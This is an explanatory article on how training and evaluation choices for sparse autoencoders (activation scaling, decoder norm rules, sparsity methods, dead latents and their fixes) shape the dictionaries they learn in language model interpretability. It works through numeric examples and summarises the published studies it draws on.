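# How training and evaluation choices shape what sparse autoencoders find

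## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which choices go into training and judging one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. The mathematics behind them, sparse coding, is decades older than language models. SAEs became a standard tool after 2023, when Anthropic trained them on a small language model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained them on much larger models in 2024.

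An SAE yields a long list of directions, most of which a researcher or a language model then labels. The list depends partly on the model being studied and partly on the team's choices in training and judging the SAE, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 3,584 entries. Researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a 3,584-dimensional space. They can record it from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds its output to, or from the output of one component, such as a layer's MLP (its block of ordinary neurons).

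Reading a model's activations one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. When there are more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere a little, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

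Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it on their own, because they can arise even when there are plenty of neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example in which one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though there is no superposition when only one neuron fires.

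Researchers use SAEs in the hope that models represent features as directions, that few features are active on any token, and that searching for sparse combinations of directions will recover them. Any of these assumptions can fail. Barez and colleagues list representations that a single direction does not describe well, and treat the linear view as an approximation that holds in some settings. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

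It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is one unit of the SAE. A feature is a property that the studied model is thought to represent, and under Barez and colleagues' definition, its activation must both predict the concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Much of the early literature used "feature" for both. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, adopted "latent" for the learned directions to avoid this confusion. A claim that a given latent corresponds to a feature needs its own evidence.

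### One vector through a small SAE

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with n entries, into a much longer list f of M latent activations. The decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of E holds the encoder vector of one latent, which detects a pattern, and each column of D holds its decoder vector, which writes a direction into the reconstruction. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. In the original design, training minimises

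L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latent activations, and the coefficient λ sets its weight.

Suppose activations have two entries, the SAE has four latents, and c is zero. The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The encoder vectors are the same four, and b is −1 for every latent. The activation to encode is x = (2, 1).

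The encoder takes the dot product of x with each encoder vector, which gives 2.0, 1.0, 2.2 and −0.4. Adding −1 gives 1.0, 0, 1.2 and −1.4, and ReLU turns this into f = (1.0, 0, 1.2, 0), so two latents are active. The decoder adds 1.0 × (1, 0) to 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) and gets x̂ = (1.96, 0.72). The squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, and the loss is 0.30. Training repeats this over millions or billions of tokens and adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average loss.

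Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few or small latent activations, and interpretable latents are a hoped-for by-product.

### Five ways to make the latents sparse

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Its main weakness is that L1 penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. If a single latent has a decoder vector of length one and its raw match with x is a, the activation that minimises the loss is a − λ/2, which is always a little less than the accurate value, a. Researchers call this shrinkage. The offset b causes a related problem. In the small example, the offset of −1 correctly silenced the second latent but also lowered the two active latents by 1.

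Gated SAEs split the encoder into two paths that share most of their weights. One path determines which latents are on, the other computes how strongly they fire, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested the design on language models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Because a Gated SAE can take 1.5 times as much compute to train, they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to keep the comparison fair.

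TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest raw matches on each token, setting the others to zero, so k fixes the sparsity level in advance. In the small example, k = 1 would keep only the third latent, at its full value of 2.2, and give x̂ = (1.76, 1.32) with a squared error of 0.16. That is twice the error, with one latent instead of two. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK beat ReLU at equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with dictionary size.

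A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, however complicated the token is. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so k is only the average per token. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the very low counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

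JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold. The latent outputs zero below the threshold and the full value above it, so screening out weak matches no longer weakens strong ones. The penalty counts active latents directly (an L0 penalty) instead of adding up their sizes. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no slope that training can follow. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, therefore substitute an artificial slope for raw matches within a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions were at least as faithful as those of TopK SAEs and more faithful than those of Gated SAEs at the same sparsity. However, a team cannot set the sparsity level directly and has to train several SAEs with different values of λ to get close to the level it wants.

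### Three common measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The small ReLU example has an L0 of 2, and the TopK version has an L0 of 1.

Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that average were zero, the guess would have a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5 on the example vector. The ReLU version would then leave 0.08/5, or 1.6%, unexplained and explain 98.4%. Real measurements average over many tokens. Some papers instead report the unexplained share, called normalised mean squared error or fraction of variance unexplained.

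Loss recovered looks at behaviour. The researcher runs the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and measures how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace the activations. If these were 3.0, 3.3 and 13, the score would be 97%.

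The score is easy to misread because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2%. Yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4's prediction loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss, which does not depend on H₀.

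Making an SAE sparser tends to make its reconstructions less accurate, so researchers usually plot accuracy against sparsity and prefer the SAE with the better curve. Gao and colleagues note that the curve can mislead at the extreme. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but it would reveal nothing about their structure.

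### The choices a team makes

Before training, a team picks the model, the layer, the site within that layer and the text. It also decides how to scale the activations and whether to discard unusual tokens, such as the markers that open and close a text, which Lieberum and colleagues leave out. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one, whereas Lieberum and colleagues divide all vectors at a site by the same number, which preserves their relative lengths.

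The next choices are the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and its strength, any limit on the length of the decoder vectors, the treatment of dead latents (latents that have stopped firing), the initial weights and the random seed used to draw them, the learning rate, and the amount of data. Published SAEs differ greatly on several of these. The table compares three well-known efforts with *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning that trained SAEs as one step in a larger analysis.

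| Source | Studied model | Dictionary size | Sparsity rule | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | ReLU, L1 penalty | 8 billion |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 (largest run) | 16 million | TopK | 40 billion |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, L0 penalty | 4 to 16 billion |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,688 | ReLU, L1 penalty | About 300,000 to 420,000 |

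The SAEs in the last row had roughly three distinct training tokens per latent, against about 2,500 in the GPT-4 run. They still explained more than 99.6% of the variance, with an L0 between about 220 and 300. SAEs can therefore score highly on variance explained with very different amounts of evidence behind each latent. The study's team chose λ by trying four values, as is common, but a different value would have produced a different dictionary.

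Judging an SAE also requires choosing which scores to compute and on which text, which latents to inspect, how to label them, and which simpler method to use as the baseline.

### What a finding can claim

Papers on SAEs draw three kinds of conclusions: that a feature exists in the studied model, that one SAE is better than another, and that SAEs are useful for a task. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue for separating claims in a similar way, because success in one area does not imply success in another. For example, a latent can help to control a model even when the proposed account of what it does inside the model is wrong.

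Researchers usually support the claim that a model has a particular feature by pointing to a labelled latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the label weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples where the latent fires. The evidence is stronger if the label also predicts where the latent does not fire, including on inputs that almost fit the label. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader explanation "stop" still scored highly.

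Training choices can determine whether an SAE learns a latent that matches a given feature, and a second run with another seed may not produce the same latent. The cleanest demonstrations use synthetic data, where the experimenter knows the true features. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 true features at k = 20 but 23.4% at k = 50. We don't know the true features of a language model, so failing to find a latent for a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

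Which of two SAEs is better can depend on the score used to compare them. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B at three sparsity levels. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at all three, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest, k = 16. They also criticise an earlier study for comparing SAEs with noticeably different L0, which can make a difference in sparsity look like a difference in design. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of sparsity against accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

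The claim that SAEs are useful for a task compares a whole procedure with an alternative. It depends on everything above, and also on how the researcher selects latents and how much effort goes into the baseline. Negative results need as much care as positive ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse a benchmark on steering a model towards a chosen output language, in which a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. But the best raw direction came from layer 20 and the best SAE direction from layer 25, and the candidate layers were not the same for both methods. The raw-activation procedure won, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the SAE itself.

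## How do activation scaling and decoder norm rules change what is learned?

Before training, a team chooses what number to multiply the activations by and whether to fix the norm (length) of the decoder vectors. Both choices shift the balance between the reconstruction and sparsity terms of the loss, so they change how many latents fire. Some versions of these choices also change which directions the SAE learns.

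### Scaling the activations changes the strength of the L1 penalty

Take the L1 loss from the previous section and keep every decoder vector at length one. Now multiply every activation vector by a number a. An SAE can follow this change exactly by keeping its matrices E and D and multiplying its offsets b and c by a. Each latent activation then grows by a factor of a, and so does the reconstruction. The penalty grows by a, but the error grows by a² because it is a square:

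L(ax) = a²‖x − x̂‖² + λa(f₁ + … + f_M) = a² [ ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/a)(f₁ + … + f_M) ]

The a² in front multiplies the loss of every candidate SAE equally, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The expression in brackets is the original loss with λ/a in place of λ. Doubling the activations therefore has the same effect as halving the L1 coefficient, which produces an SAE with more active latents.

This holds for the best possible SAE, but training may not reach the same one. The initial weights and training step sizes do not rescale automatically, and offsets that must change by a times as much may take longer to learn. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate for the offset c should in theory grow with the norm of the data, but they found that varying it over a very wide range had little effect on quality in practice.

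Some code divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, which reverses the effect. The variance also grows by a², so the error term stays the same while the penalty still grows by a. Multiplying the activations by a is then the same as multiplying λ by a, so larger activations give a sparser SAE. This matters whenever a team uses one λ for several layers without rescaling. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports typical norms of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B and about 407 at layer 27. If the two layers differed only in scale, the same λ would be about seven times weaker at layer 27 under the plain loss and about seven times stronger under the variance-divided loss.

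Other details of the loss also affect the effective λ. Averaging the squared error over the n entries of a vector, instead of summing it, multiplies the effective λ by n. If the loss uses the error itself rather than its square, scaling the activations by a multiplies both terms by a, so the effective λ doesn't change. With squared error and an L0 penalty, which counts active latents, the same scaling is equivalent to dividing λ by a². A TopK SAE has no sparsity coefficient for scaling to affect.

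Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, gives an idea of how much this can matter. The team trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on small models, using three L1 coefficients at each of three sites. The table gives each SAE's L0.

| Site | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
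| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

If a team means to train on the residual stream with λ = 5 but accidentally feeds in activations 2.5 times too large, it is effectively training with λ = 2 and would get an L0 of about 82 instead of 33. The mistake would be easy to miss because it makes the reconstruction look better. Loss recovered was 95.7% at λ = 2 and 90.4% at λ = 5.

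Anthropic scaled each dataset to an average norm of √n so that a given λ would mean the same thing for different models. The table suggests that this only partly works, since λ = 5 still gave an L0 anywhere from 33 to 70. The notes also warn that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. The team reported these measurements of sparsity and reconstruction, but not whether the latents in the λ = 2 and λ = 5 SAEs represent the same things.

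### The decoder norm loophole

The derivation above assumed decoder vectors of length one. If they can have any length, the plain L1 penalty can be reduced without making the SAE sparser. In the small ReLU example of the previous section, the latent activations were 1.0 and 1.2, and the penalty was 0.22. Dividing the encoder vectors and offsets by 10 reduces the activations to 0.10 and 0.12, and making the decoder vectors ten times longer keeps the reconstruction exactly the same. The penalty falls to 0.022, and further rescaling can bring it as close to zero as desired. The same latents remain active, so the penalty can no longer switch any of them off.

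This problem was known before SAEs were applied to language models. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), a paper on autoencoders for images, describes it as a scale ambiguity that comes with L1 penalties, and avoids it by giving the decoder weights unit norm. Bricken and colleagues used the same fix in 2023. In the procedure described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each training update removes the part of the gradient that points along the decoder vector, since it would only change the vector's length, and resets the length to one. Unit-norm decoder vectors also make a penalty on the size of the decoder weights constant, which matters for attempts to stabilise SAEs through weight regularisation.

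The other fix leaves the norms free and charges for them. Anthropic's 2024 recipe replaced the L1 penalty with

λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_M‖d_M‖)

where d_i is the decoder vector of latent i. Dividing f_i by 10 and making d_i ten times longer now leaves the penalty unchanged. The quantity that matters is the product f_i‖d_i‖, which is the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

An SAE trained this way can be converted to unit norm without changing its output. The conversion multiplies each latent's encoder vector and offset b by the length of its decoder vector, then divides the decoder vector by that length. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent's threshold is also multiplied by the same length. For example, suppose a latent has encoder vector (0.4, 0.3), offset −0.5 and decoder vector (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2. On the input (2, 1) it fires at 0.6 and writes (0.96, 0.72). After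 conversion, the encoder vector is (0.8, 0.6), the offset is −1 and the decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6). The latent now fires at 1.2 and still writes (0.96, 0.72).

This conversion matters when comparing latent activations across SAEs, because without it an activation of 0.6 in one SAE may mean the same as 1.2 in another. The two fixes also have the same best solutions under an L1 penalty, since the conversion turns any SAE with free norms into a unit-norm SAE with the same loss. Any difference in their results must therefore come from how training reaches a solution.

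Anthropic considered the weighted penalty its most important change from the 2023 recipe. With large dictionaries, the older recipe often led to higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents. Near-duplicate latents are a property of the dictionary, so this is some evidence that the recipe as a whole affects what is learned. However, the team changed several things at once and did not test every decision separately, so we can't tell how much of the effect is due to the norm rule. The team also described the work as aimed only at lowering the loss, which is not the ultimate goal.

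### Shrinkage hits weak activations hardest

Unit-norm decoder vectors close the loophole, but the L1 penalty still causes the shrinkage described in the previous section, which lowers each activation by λ/2. Suppose that a single latent should fire at 2 and that λ = 1. The SAE chooses its activation f to minimise

(2 − f)² + f

The loss (2 − f)² + f has slope −2(2 − f) + 1, which is zero at f = 1.5. An activation of 2 would give a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 2. An activation of 1.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so training favors an imperfect reconstruction.

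The penalty reduces every activation by λ/2, so weak activations lose a much larger share of their value, and a latent that should fire at less than λ/2 does not fire at all. With λ = 1, an activation of 20 falls to 19.5, a loss of 2.5%. An activation of 0.6 falls to 0.1, a loss of 83%, and an activation of 0.4 falls to 0. The penalty can therefore also prevent the autoencoder from learning a feature that is only ever weakly present.

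The L1 penalty can also change the directions that latents learn. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both are present with strength 1, so the activation vector is (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct it perfectly with a total activation of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal does so with an activation of only 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours the merged latent on these tokens. The merged latent reconstructs tokens with only one of the features badly, so which solution has the lower overall loss depends on how often the features occur together.

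Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether L1 SAEs reconstruct worse than Gated SAEs only because shrinkage makes their latent activations too small. They took a trained L1 SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap. They concluded that the Gated SAE's advantage came mostly from learning better directions.

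That evidence about the dictionary is indirect because it comes from reconstruction scores. They also ran a small test on the latents themselves. People rated 342 latents from two larger models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. So the two designs probably learn different directions, but it is unclear whether people find one set easier to understand.

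Later recipes limit shrinkage by making the penalty level off. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the penalty for each latent is λ times tanh(4f_i‖d_i‖), where f_i‖d_i‖ is the length of the vector the latent adds and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and flattens out at 1. The penalty is 0.38λ when the length is 0.1, and almost exactly λ when it is 1 or 10. Shrinking a strong activation therefore barely reduces the penalty. The flattening changes the effect of scaling again, because larger activations are further along the flat part of the curve.

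### One constant for the dataset or one per token

Most teams divide all activation vectors at a site by the same constant, but they choose different constants. Anthropic's 2025 recipe, like its 2024 one, scales the average norm to √n, where n is the number of entries in each vector. Lieberum and colleagues set the average squared norm to 1, because raw norms in Gemma 2 vary by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. L1 coefficients therefore need converting between the two conventions. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so √n is 48, and an L1 coefficient of 5 under Anthropic's convention corresponds to about 0.1 under Lieberum and colleagues' convention.

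Papers can also describe scaling ambiguously. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, describes normalising each input to a norm of √D, where D is the length of the vector. But its formula gives a single scaling constant for the whole dataset, √D divided by the average norm. The two methods produce different training data.

After training, a team can build the scaling factor into the SAE so that it accepts raw activations. If training divided the activations by s, the team multiplies b, c and any thresholds by s and leaves the matrices unchanged. Without this step, the offsets and thresholds are wrong by a factor of s for raw activations, and the wrong latents will fire. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled their published SAEs this way.

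Scaling every token to the same norm, as Gao and colleagues do, is a bigger change than multiplying all activations by one constant, because it discards the differences in norm between tokens. They train on activations after the model's normalisation step, partly because the model's later components read the activations in that form. This also makes every token count equally in the loss. Without it, a token with ten times the norm contributes a hundred times as much squared error for the same relative mistake, so the SAE will use more of its capacity on high-norm tokens.

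Whether the discarded norm matters depends on the model. Most recent language models apply RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length, before each layer's components process it. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. But random tokens often have similar norms, so swapping norms is often a small change. In another test, they either replaced the direction with a random one or multiplied the norm by between 0.5 and 5. Changing the direction had only 2.2 times as much effect at layer 9 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. The norm still has some effect under RMSNorm because later layers add their outputs to the vector, and the same addition changes a longer vector's direction less.

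An SAE can save each token's norm and use it to restore the scale of the reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this and counts the saved norm as an extra coefficient, so a TopK SAE with k = 64 uses 64 + 1 numbers per token. A second version also subtracts and saves the average of the vector's entries. Its reconstruction figures were within 0.3% of the first version's on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. These figures again measure reconstruction, not the latents.

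### How long vectors take up slots under BatchTopK

Under per-token TopK, a token's norm makes little difference to which latents fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that lengthening a token's vector multiplies all of its raw matches by the same factor, so their order stays the same. This is exact only if the offsets do not matter. Under BatchTopK, a token's norm matters more because latents on different tokens compete for the same slots.

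Suppose a batch has two tokens and two slots. The first token has a norm of 10, but its cosine similarities with its two best latents are only 0.3 and 0.25. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, up to a maximum of 1.) The second token has a norm of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one latent. The raw matches (norm times cosine similarity) are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.9, so the first token gets both slots. If the SAE ranked by cosine similarity, each token would get one.

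Naihin and Stambler built an SAE that can choose between these two ways of scoring. Its raw match for latent i is

e^b · ‖x − c‖^a · cos(x − c, w_i) + b_i

where w_i is the encoder vector, b_i is the latent's offset, and a and b are learned. (This b is a separate number from the offsets b_i.) If a = 1, the score is the usual dot product up to a constant, and if a = 0, the norm does not matter. In one version all latents share the same a and b, and in the other each latent has its own.

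Standard and cosine-scored SAEs trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens and k = 80, both explained 77% of the variance. The single best latent was then used to classify text by topic, language and other labels in eight datasets. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the cosine SAE with one exponent per latent. The largest gain was on identifying languages, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 99.2%. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, with 91.5% against 88.0%.

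To find out where the difference came from, they paired latents from the two SAEs that fired on similar tokens and had similar decoder vectors. Only 8,661 latents matched. The standard SAE's unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 57% for the cosine SAE. When they restricted both SAEs to matched latents, the gap in accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 2.0. They concluded that latents that respond to norm take up most of the standard SAE's dictionary, so it fails to learn many features that the cosine SAE finds.

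The results better support a weaker conclusion, that the standard SAE's dictionary apparently did contain directions useful for these tasks, but the usual score was bad at reading them out. In a separate experiment with 50 million tokens, both kinds of SAE were trained and their scores were then swapped without changing any weights. The standard SAE's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3% when read with the cosine score, almost matching the 76.6% of the SAE trained with that score. However, the swap also reduced explained variance from 71% to 60%. This experiment used fewer tokens than the main one, and the gap between the SAEs may have a different cause after longer training.

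A language model could describe 20.1% of the standard SAE's latents and 19.2% of the cosine SAE's well enough to predict their activity. We might expect the standard SAE to do worse if most of its latents only detected norm, and Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that these latents may carry information that their eight tasks do not measure. However, removing the 500 latents most relevant to a concept did far more unintended damage in the standard SAE (0.30 against 0.017 on their measure), although the effect on the concept itself was similar. This suggests that the dictionaries do differ in ways that matter for controlling a model.

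The size of the cosine SAE's advantage is uncertain. In three experiments with nominally the same model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity and 50 million training tokens, the standard BatchTopK SAE scored 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1%. The cosine SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, but the baseline scores varied by 20 points.

In Naihin and Stambler's experiments, training moved the learned exponent a towards using the norm, and it is not clear where it would have stopped. The exponent started at 0, and at layer 27 its average rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Naihin and Stambler instead present the learned values as evidence that training tends towards ignoring the norm, since no latent's exponent rose above 0.5.

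An SAE that ignored activation norms and scored latents only by cosine similarity explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents died, because scores between −1 and 1 were too small to reconstruct vectors with norms in the hundreds. Saving the norm and restoring it after decoding fixed this. The SAE then explained 76.7% of the variance and reached 78.3% accuracy on the classification tasks.

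The full version of *Size Doesn't Matter* shows that the problem is not limited to BatchTopK, the setting described in its conference abstract. With per-token TopK, the cosine SAE was still 7 points more accurate than the standard SAE, which competition between tokens can't explain. The standard encoder vectors can also grow to different lengths, which lets a few latents be selected on most tokens, and over 90% of the latents in the standard per-token SAE died. Fixing the length of the encoder vectors revived some of them but did not improve accuracy.

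The advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points. It disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, a normalisation step that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Naihin and Stambler could not train JumpReLU SAEs at a comparable sparsity, so we don't know whether published JumpReLU dictionaries such as Gemma Scope have the same problem. They report that the standard SAE's unmatched latents fired on vectors averaging 48 times the typical norm, which suggests that a small number of extreme tokens cause much of the effect. Leaving such tokens out of training might be a simpler, partial remedy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this in one test by removing activations with more than ten times the median norm.

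## What are dead latents, and do the fixes for them change the dictionary?

In several of the experiments described so far, most of an SAE's latents stopped firing. A latent is called dead if it does not fire over a large, stated number of tokens. Dead latents use memory and computing time but add nothing to the reconstruction. The common fixes change the initialization or the training objective, so they may also affect latents that never died.

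### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. If a latent's raw match with a token is −1.4, ReLU turns it into zero, and it would do the same to −1.39. Since the small change has no effect on the loss, the token provides no correction to the latent's weights. If this happens on every token, the latent stays at zero unless changes elsewhere in the SAE make it fire again.

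An L1 penalty can kill a latent because it sets to zero any activation that would be below λ/2 without the penalty, as the previous section showed. A latent that starts with an unhelpful decoder vector reduces the error only slightly, so training weakens it each time it fires, until it stops firing. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but a latent can still die if its raw match is never among the k largest.

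Some latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Simon, Adams and Zou, gives an example in which one entry of the activation vector is about 1,000 on every token and the other entries vary around zero. A latent with an encoder weight of −0.01 on that entry gets about −10 from it and never fires, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 gets about +10 and always fires.

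The size of the problem depends on γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the typical length of the variation around it. For a random starting dictionary tested on 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents with a negative raw match on every sample is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 30% at γ = 8, and approaches 50% as γ grows. Competition under TopK kills more. With the same settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, so this cause matters most for protein and vision models.

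### A wide SAE can be a small one

If 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, the SAE has at most 9,600 usable directions. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million of them alive. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures, and reconstruction was much worse. The dictionary size stated in a paper can therefore be several times the number of latents the SAE uses.

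In an experiment on ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts matched at least one latent. A standard SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73 concepts. An SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 after they set its offset c to the centre of the activations, which removed the cause of latents being dead at the start.

### A direction that recurred in every run

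Bricken and colleagues found that most latents in their widest SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda replicated the work and found that these latents had nearly parallel encoder vectors, although their decoder vectors looked random. The shared encoder direction was the same across random seeds. Nanda found no clear interpretation of it, though its recurrence could mean that it reflects something about the language model.

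Anthropic's February 2024 notes proposed an explanation based on the training procedure. Some neurons in the studied model are weakly active on all text. The 2023 SAEs subtracted the offset c from the activations before encoding them, so each of these neurons gave the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input. A weight of the opposite sign then acts like a negative offset. For example, a weight of −0.5 on a constant input of 0.2 lowers the raw match by 0.1 on every token.

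When the L1 penalty pushes a latent's activation down, training can therefore lower the latent's offset b and also adjust its weights on the weakly active neurons. Latents that never developed a useful decoder direction were pushed mostly downward, which reduced their weights on all other neurons almost to zero. Nearly all latents had similar weights on the weakly active neurons, but useful latents also had large weights on other neurons.

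Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models but called it only a potential explanation. If it is right, the shared direction was a by-product of the L1 penalty killing latents before they became useful. A direction that recurs across seeds therefore does not necessarily represent a feature.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

The 2023 remedy was resampling, which gives dead latents new weights at set points in training so that they point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines four times per run. Resampling many latents at once disrupts training. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a 2024 post that released SAEs for GPT-2 small, describes the loss spiking after each resampling and taking a long time to settle.

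In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss on every training step:

1. Compute the SAE's normal reconstruction and its remaining error.
2. Run the SAE again using only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, replacing ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale the result to half the length of the remaining error.
4. Measure the squared difference between the scaled result and the remaining error.
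5. Scale that number to the size of the normal reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The scaling factors are constants in the gradient computation. The exponential matters because it is positive and has a nonzero gradient even when the pre-activation is negative.

Suppose the fourth latent of the small ReLU SAE in the first section is dead. On x = (2, 1), the remaining error is (0.04, 0.28), which has length 0.28. The latent has a raw match of −1.4 and a decoder vector of (−0.6, 0.8), so its exponential activation is 0.25. After scaling, its output has length 0.14. A length of 0.2 in that direction would reduce the error most, so training raises the latent's raw match. Training also turns the decoder vector towards the error.

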